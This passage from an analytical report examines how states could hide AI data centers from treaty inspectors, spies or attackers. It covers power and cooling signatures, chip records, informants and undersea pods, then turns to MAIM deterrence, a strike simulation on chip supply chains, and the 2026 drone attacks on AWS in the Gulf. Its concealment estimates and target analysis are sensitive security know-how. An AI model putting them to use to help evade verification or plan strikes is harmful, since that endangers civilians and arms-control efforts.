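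The hider can stay out of these records by generating its own power, although generators are visible too. Koopmanschap and Barten consider self-generation fairly easy at any scale, and they expect policies that encourage data centers to bring their own generators to make it look normal.

In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, Jacobs describes how Epoch AI researchers used gas-turbine permits and satellite images to track the power supply of Colossus 2. A state with a nuclear navy could instead power a hidden data center with naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

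The same amount of computing also becomes easier to hide over time, because newer chips need less power to do it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 32 megawatts in three years (130 ÷ 1.6³).

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. Actual cooling capacity can be twice or half the calculated figure, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, but a searcher who only wants to find the site doesn't need a precise estimate.

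Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment reveals even a fairly small hidden data center. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Someone hiding a data center could use one of the larger buildings, where a tower looks normal, but would then need about nine times the floor space.

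### Construction, chip purchases and network traffic

Satellite images can show a data center campus being built over months, and building permits often describe it in advance. Some developers already obscure their projects with front companies or undisclosed cloud contracts, as PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports. A state could go further and disguise the construction as a mine or a factory. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity, but they have to be near the suspected site, and the builder may be able to dampen the vibrations.

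The hider can also avoid new construction by putting extra chips in a known data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including hiding chips in secret rooms and moving them to another part of the building during an inspection. The existing power lines, cooling equipment and staff then help conceal the extra chips. Inspectors can compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need, although Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult if the site has both old and new chips.

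Buying AI chips leaves records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had located only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster.

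Someone building a hidden data center can buy smuggled chips or stockpile chips before anyone starts tracking them, but the chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost $9 billion. At the same cost per unit, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4.5 billion, which is hard to keep out of company accounts.

Documents can also expose a project before it is built. PurePC's *Chiny obchodzą amerykańskie sankcje* reports that Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at 36 data centers in western China. The documents gave no source for the chips, and American officials believed that China had only about 25,000 of them. The discovery shows that a large purchase is hard to plan in secret, but not that the data centers ever received the chips.

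Network traffic is the easiest sign to remove. When a model trains at one site, the heavy traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can cut the outside connection. A disconnected site can't serve the public, which is also true of the isolated centers that security designers propose.

### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of credited contributors to show how many people might reveal a secret project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as construction workers and suppliers' employees. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that local residents who notice something odd might also reveal a project.

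Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of revealing it. If 500 people know, the chance that the secret gets out within a year is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.92, or 92 percent.

If only 50 know, it is 22 percent. The hider can try to reduce the number of people who know by using a small, closely watched team and telling builders as little as possible, but a small team works more slowly. Disguising the site can also involve more people. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and a hider who hires one exposes the secret to employees who could sell it. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of engineers a project needs, though people may still have to build and maintain the site.

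### How many places a searcher must consider

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten published a study of how the search for a hidden data center changes as the site gets smaller. Their data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which probably missed many Chinese and company-owned facilities.

| Hidden hardware | Power | Cooling equipment | Known data centers above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
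| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Towers or large chiller plants | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

One team inspecting one site per day would need one to four years to visit every data center above 10 megawatts. Visiting every data center above 0.1 megawatts would take that team 27 to 82 years, but 100 teams could finish in under a year.

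A tour of known data centers would find chips hidden inside them but would miss a site disguised as something else. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and a 0.1-megawatt site could be hidden among them. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads to check.

Satellite images narrow the search only for larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classification program that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. They conclude that searchers can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold comes from a single analysis and that researchers have barely studied active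 concealment.

### One large site or twenty small ones

Someone hiding a data center could exploit this weakness by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. Training one model across several sites is less efficient, but they argue that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30 percent more.

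Each small site is harder to find, but the 20 sites together leave more traces. The hider needs 20 buildings, power connections and maintenance crews, as well as data links or couriers between the sites. Suppose searchers would have a 90 percent chance of finding the single large site and only a 10 percent chance of finding each small one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 is

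1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88 percent.

On average, searchers would find two of the data centers. The hider would still have nine-tenths of its hardware, unless the first discovery led searchers to the rest through a shared supplier or an employee who knew several addresses.

Dividing the hardware among 20 sites may also make the weights easier to steal. In a common form of distributed training, each site works with its own complete copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others, so a thief would have 20 copies to look for.

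Researchers disagree about how well searchers could exploit the additional traces. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that smaller sites have fewer employees and attract less attention. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners could work even if the hider used many small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it "highly unlikely" that such a network could stay secret. MIRI advocates an international agreement under which governments would combine several detection methods. A spy agency looking for one company's backup sites would have much less cooperation.

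### Data centers under water

Optical satellites and radar cannot detect a machine 35 meters below the surface of the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could exploit this to train a model secretly on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster in the study would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

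Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran off the Scottish coast from 2018 to 2020, was a single pod of 864 servers that drew 0.24 megawatts and had no AI chips. Still, Teague and colleagues expect no serious difficulty with electricity or cooling, since undersea cables already carry far more power and cold water is plentiful.

The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians don't have to fix every interruption by hand, but they regularly have to reseat connectors and clean optical fibers, which they can't do in a sealed pod. The owner would have to lift the pod out of the water or install enough spare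 chips and connections to work around the faults. Teague and colleagues think only a rich state could manage this, and only if it cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

Once the cluster was running, its heat would be hard to detect. The rise in water temperature is roughly

heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing).

In an unfavorable case for the hider, a 200-megawatt cluster is 100 meters wide, the heat spreads through only 10 meters of water, and the current moves at 0.17 meters per second. Seawater takes about 4 million joules per cubic meter to warm by one degree, so the rise is

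200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) = 0.29°C.

The rise in water temperature is about the same as natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster than the estimate assumes. In a calm lake, the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4 degrees, so sheltered water is a poor place to hide a data center. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

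The cluster's construction would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pods. Once the cluster was built, repair ships would keep returning to the same spot.

Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a much less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. On land, builders can disguise the construction more easily and technicians can reach the machines. Land sites may be easier to detect once running, but Teague and colleagues judge that their less conspicuous construction probably makes up for this.

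An owner who fears attack has a further reason to avoid the seabed, since an underwater data center could be easy to destroy even if it is hard to find. Teague and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary underwater speakers disrupted hard drives within minutes. They also point to the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, after which investigators struggled to establish who was responsible.

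### Hiding from thieves and bombers

The findings on satellites and informants apply best to a hostile state, which can use both without the owner's consent. Inspectors may get electricity records and staff interviews under a treaty, but a foreign spy agency would have to hack the electricity company or recruit an insider. Criminals have fewer means, but they can look up many existing campuses on Epoch AI's public map.

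A company would also find it harder to hide a data center than the states in these studies would. A government can close its airspace, restrict the press and power the site with a naval reactor, whereas a company needs permits, lenders and suppliers, and usually wants customers to know it has plenty of computing capacity. Estimates of what a state could hide are therefore optimistic when applied to a private developer.

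The signs that matter depend on the attacker. Hiding a data center doesn't stop a hacker with a stolen password, who doesn't need to know where the building is, but it can hinder a burglar or a missile crew, who need its location. An inspector who suspects a warehouse can ask to look inside, while a commander has to decide whether to bomb it on the same suspicion. A disguise that would fail against inspectors might therefore still prevent a strike, at least if the attacker fears hitting the wrong building.

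Stored weights avoid most of these problems. An encrypted drive in an ordinary data center adds no noticeable power use, heat or traffic, and Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it. Of the means of detection in these studies, informants are the main risk for a drive. If five people know where it is and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 2.5 percent per year.

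## Destroyed data centers: a strike simulation and two wars

A government that fears an attack on its AI data centers has good reason to hide them, harden them or spread them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that the world would be more stable if rivals could find and destroy one another's largest AI sites. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

### Deterrence through vulnerability

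Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might be able to dominate every other. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, the three expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival gets close to building it. These powers would then stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centers or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to race toward superintelligence.

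The threat works only if rivals know roughly what would trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes one proposed red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The proposal's supporters expect such an effort to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, then attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

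Under MAIM, data centers should therefore be remote and visible. A strike on a remote site kills fewer civilians, so the threat of one is more believable, and rivals can watch a visible site instead of guessing.

A small example shows how much the threat depends on vulnerability. Suppose a government would gain 10 from winning the race and lose 5 if a rival sabotaged its project. If s is the chance of successful sabotage, the government expects

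10 × (1 − s) − 5 × s = 10 − 15s,

so racing pays whenever s is below two-thirds. At 80 percent the government expects to lose 2 and stays out. If it spreads its hardware over enough sites to cut the rival's chance to 50 percent, it expects to gain 2.5 and races.

Concealment has a similar effect because a rival can't threaten a site it doesn't know about. But concealment can also make an attack more likely, because a government that suspects a hidden project but can't find it may strike the known sites early, while that might still help.

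The MAIM deterrent conflicts more with protecting hardware than with backing up weights, because backups don't replace destroyed chips. A surviving copy would still spare the attacked state from retraining its current model.

### What rivals can see and what they would dare

To succeed, the saboteur has to notice the project in time, decide to attack, and do enough damage, and critics of MAIM doubt all three. If each step has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.8³, or 51 percent, and the government in the example would race. Deterring that government would require a chance of about 88 percent for each step.

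Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions whether rivals would notice AI progress in time. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested a nuclear device in Kazakhstan, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. AI progress leaves no such residue. The cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers, much as the Sputnik satellite had in 1957.

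Making the buildings visible only partly solves this. A satellite can show a campus's size and cooling equipment, but the same chips can serve customers one day and run automated research the next. Strong protection against theft makes the problem worse, because a data center with no network connection gives outsiders less to observe. Rivals would need inspectors or spies inside, and the owner may regard either as a security risk.

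*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across sites will eventually remove the need for big data centers, so a rival would have no obvious target. Until then, owners may guard their sites so well that covert sabotage fails and missiles are the only remaining option, which would risk nuclear escalation.

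Deciding to attack is also harder under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence estimate. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a credible deterrent even if a rival led in superintelligence. If its leaders believe this, they have less reason to risk war over a data center.

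These objections are more about politics than engineering. A public simulation of strikes on American and Chinese hardware addresses the remaining condition, that an attack would do enough damage.

### How the strike simulation works

In the simulation, an attacker wants to prevent AI from reaching a chosen level of capability, expressed as an amount of effective computing, which combines the physical computing used for training with the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for the same result doubles effective computing without any new chips.

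The simulation estimates each country's hardware over time from a forecast of global chip supply and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China's share falls from about 14 percent of the world total to 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming the United States restricts smuggling and remote access. Software progress depends partly on hardware, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The simulation removes some of the hardware, recalculates the forecast and measures how much later the country reaches the chosen capability.

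The smallest attacks hit either the largest data centers, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's computing, or the factories that make and package AI chips. A medium attack hits both. The largest attack also destroys 90 percent of new computing every month.

A single strike on data centers achieves little, even if it destroys 90 percent of the hardware, because the total grows so quickly. In a simpler example with invented numbers, a country has 100 units of hardware and its total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units. Over the next year the country builds the 100 units it had planned, so it ends the year with 110. Without the attack, it would have reached 110 in less than two months, so it is about ten months behind schedule. After three years it has 710 units instead of the planned 800 and is only about two months behind.

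Attacking chip factories produces the opposite pattern. The table shows how far this country would fall behind its original hardware schedule. It does not include software. The simulated attack on factories cuts future production by 90 percent.

| What the attack destroys | Immediately | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing hardware | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
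| 90% of future chip production | 0 | 10 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| Both | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months |

The full simulation shows the same broad pattern. Attacks on the supply chain cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centers alone, but only if they come early. Once a developer has most of the chips it needs, destroying the factories comes too late. This is a problem for attackers, because evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence is likely to appear late. Combining both attacks keeps them effective for longer but adds little to the peak delay.

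For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. The author suggests thinking of physical attacks, whatever their date, as a delay of roughly one to five years.

### Pooling the hardware that survives

The country under attack can also shorten the delay by giving most of its remaining hardware to one developer. In the simulation, the government assigns 90% of all surviving and future computing power to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research and development.

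Suppose the leading company owned 20 of the country's 100 units before the attack. The simulation assumes that such a company initially spends 37 percent of its frontier computing on customers, which leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack destroys 80 of the 100 units. If the company receives nine-tenths of the remaining 20, it has 18 units for research, more than it had before. The attack would have to destroy about 86 percent of the country's hardware to reduce the company's research computing.

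In the simulation, pooling computing power almost offsets the effect of the medium attack. After an attack on chip factories alone, pooling can leave the leading developer with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could have this effect if it frightened the American government into pooling computing power.

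Pooling puts hardware under one organization's control but doesn't require moving it to one site. A country could keep its chips at 50 locations and still assign them all to one project. Some work, such as running many separate experiments, divides easily among sites. Training a single model is harder to divide, so the simulation may overstate what a developer could do with surviving chips scattered across many sites.

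The results also assume that the government pays for reconstruction. Private investors and insurers would probably hesitate to finance a new campus while strikes continued. Other users would lose their computing, which could be politically difficult even in wartime.

### How concentration changes the number of targets

The simulation calculates delay from the percentage of computing destroyed, so spreading the same chips over more sites makes a 90 percent loss harder to inflict but doesn't change the delay it causes. Most computing is now moving into very large campuses, and an attacker could destroy most of a country's capacity by hitting roughly a few dozen of them. The author conservatively expects an attack to involve several dozen targets, including the chip supply chain.

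Destroying the last part of a country's computing hardware can require hitting far more sites than destroying the first part. Suppose 20 campuses each hold 4 percent of the hardware and 200 smaller sites each hold 0.1 percent. An attacker could destroy half of the hardware by hitting 13 campuses and 80 percent by hitting all 20, but would have to hit another 100 sites to reach 90 percent. If the country instead divided its hardware equally among the 220 sites, the attacker would have to hit 110 to destroy half and 198 to destroy 90 percent.

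Destroying one site can also take several weapons, because the attacker may have to hit separate computing halls or grid connections. China would find such strikes especially difficult because it would have more targets to destroy than the United States would and less ability to strike at long range. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would also reduce China's own supply of imported and smuggled chips.

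Spreading out data centers does not protect the chip factories, though. The author puts the number of leading chipmaking and packaging plants at no more than ten, so a country could have hundreds of computing sites and still lose its source of replacement chips in a few strikes.

If a developer keeps a model's weights only where the model runs, an attacker destroying its data centers needs to hit few additional targets to destroy the weights too. If the developer also keeps an offline copy elsewhere, such as on a single drive in a distant safe, it still has the trained model even if an attacker destroys every large data center. That copy can prevent the delay of retraining the model, which the simulation leaves out because it counts only computing.

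### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged several data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, at about the same time. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American military bases, after the United States and Israel had attacked it.

The first damage came on the afternoon of March 1. MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes an AWS update that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and fire. The next morning, AWS reported that a local power problem had affected another part of its UAE network. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said for the first time on March 3 that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged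 a third, in Bahrain.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers, physically separate from those in other zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones back one another up after a local failure such as a fire or power cut. A customer that keeps its data in two zones can lose a building in one and keep running in the other. Customers have to arrange any more distant backup themselves.

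The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region. The third was still running on March 3, but The Nation Thailand quotes AWS as saying that some services there suffered because they depended on the damaged zones.

Zones protect well against accidents, since a fire in one building seldom coincides with a fire in another several kilometers away. War removes this protection because the attacker can choose to hit several buildings together. The zones were in the same country and within range of the same weapons, so their separation would not have helped much unless the attacker had run out of drones or decided to stop.

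| Time in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones impaired | One zone impaired |
| April | AWS expects repairs to take several months | Another zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| Mid-September | Data held only in one zone is beyond recovery | Data held only in the region is beyond recovery |
| Late October | Parts of the region still unavailable | Still unavailable, with the next update due in early 2027 |

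At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's description of structural damage, broken power supplies and water damage from firefighting at its facilities.

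AWS said in September that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its services across several zones "are designed to withstand," according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It had tried every option for recovering data that customers had not moved. By then AWS listed all three UAE zones as affected, and work continued on two of them.

Nearly eight months after the attack, neither region had fully recovered. Customers with copies elsewhere did much better. After the first damage in Bahrain, AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most moved before the April failure took the whole region offline. The time between the attacks was long enough to copy data abroad but far too short to build another data center.

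### What the attacks imply for AI models

In its updates, AWS referred to customers' "data and resources" without specifying whether these included AI models, so it is unclear whether anyone lost weights. A bank that had adapted a model to its own records and stored the only copy in the failed UAE zone would have lost it permanently. A frontier developer that rented AWS machines to serve users in the Gulf would almost certainly have had copies of the weights in other countries, so it would have lost local capacity but not the model.

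The developer could also have sent a new copy of the file over a fast connection within hours, while the repairs in the Gulf had already lasted more than seven months. This difference supports keeping distant replicas to guard against loss, but a quick transfer is possible only if the developer still has an intact copy and a working connection.

The attacks led the UAE to rethink its plan for a 26-square-kilometer, 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. In September, sources told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country, perhaps with air defenses and some underground sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that details were subject to review.

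Dividing 5 gigawatts among ten sites would leave 500 megawatts at each, still far too much to hide easily. The split would force an attacker to hit more targets, but all ten sites would be in the same small country, within reach of Iranian drones. The sites would also need separate power stations and cables, or an attacker could disable several without hitting them.

Secrecy already seems to have failed at the original campus. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the project's first phase, as a possible target and boasting that they could see everything. The video included a map of the supposed site, and two sources told Reuters where the real one was, The Straits Times reports. The first phase has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and a cost of $30 billion.

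EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued as of late October, despite the threat and much higher insurance costs. That week, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and funds that give money, land or energy to AI companies he accuses of helping Iran's enemies.

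None of this tests MAIM directly. Iran was already at war, and its targets were cloud data centers in countries without nuclear weapons. The attacks show that a state will hit commercial data centers under those conditions. They provide little evidence about whether China or the United States would strike the other's AI campus in peacetime to stop a research project. The March outages disrupted some banking services far from the damaged buildings, which casts doubt on the idea that a remote location would spare civilians.

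### Ukraine's data abroad

Ukraine moved its data before it had lost its main systems. According to an account Microsoft published in June 2022, Ukrainian law had long kept government data off the public cloud, so ministries ran their systems on servers in government buildings. Parliament changed the law on February 17, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and over the following months the government transferred much of its important data to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft wrote that an early Russian cruise missile attack hit a government data center.

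Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said on March 9 that the first plan was still to protect the systems inside Ukraine, and that moving data abroad was a fallback that needed further legal changes. Officials had already moved some equipment and backups to safer parts of the country. The February law was therefore only one step, and Ukraine did part of the work while under attack.

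Microsoft presented the public cloud as a lesson of the war, and it had a commercial interest in doing so because it sells cloud services, many of which it gave Ukraine free of charge. Its account credits the transfer with helping the government keep working, but there was no comparable government that had relied on encrypted drives in an embassy or on well-protected bunkers. Amazon, which also helped with the transfer, had the same commercial interest.

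A missile that destroys a server in Kyiv can't destroy a copy in another country. The foreign copies also had political protection that the Gulf zones lacked. Russia had missiles that could reach much of Europe, but attacking a data center in a NATO country would have risked a war with the alliance. An AI developer choosing a place for a replica should therefore consider which countries would go to war if it were attacked, as well as how far away it is.

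Ukraine's transfer of government records is a better comparison for moving weights than for replacing AI hardware. Amazon said in 2022 that it had helped Ukraine move more than 10 petabytes of data, the size of 5,000 copies of a two-terabyte model. The records could then be hosted on ordinary servers that cloud companies already had in Europe. A developer that sent its weights abroad would need thousands of unused AI chips at the destination to keep serving the same number of customers, and it might not find them in a global shortage.

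### Why destruction says little about theft

Iran's drones destroyed machines and cut owners off from their data, but they gave Iran no way to read the disks. The main published measures of the damage, such as lost data and months of outage, also track loss rather than theft. A company that kept ten identical replicas and one that kept a single replica much better protected against theft could score equally well on these measures if at least one copy survived at each.

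Moving the data to safety may also have increased the risk of theft. Customers that copied their data out of Bahrain, often in a hurry, created a second copy and may have been unable to erase the first after the region went offline. Ukraine's transfer brought foreign companies, new administrators and new network connections into contact with government data. Public accounts don't show whether anyone used these opportunities to steal data, and a successful spy would have had good reason to keep the theft secret.

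A developer that already has encrypted backups abroad and keeps the key elsewhere can avoid this rush, because it only has to move the key when an attack comes.
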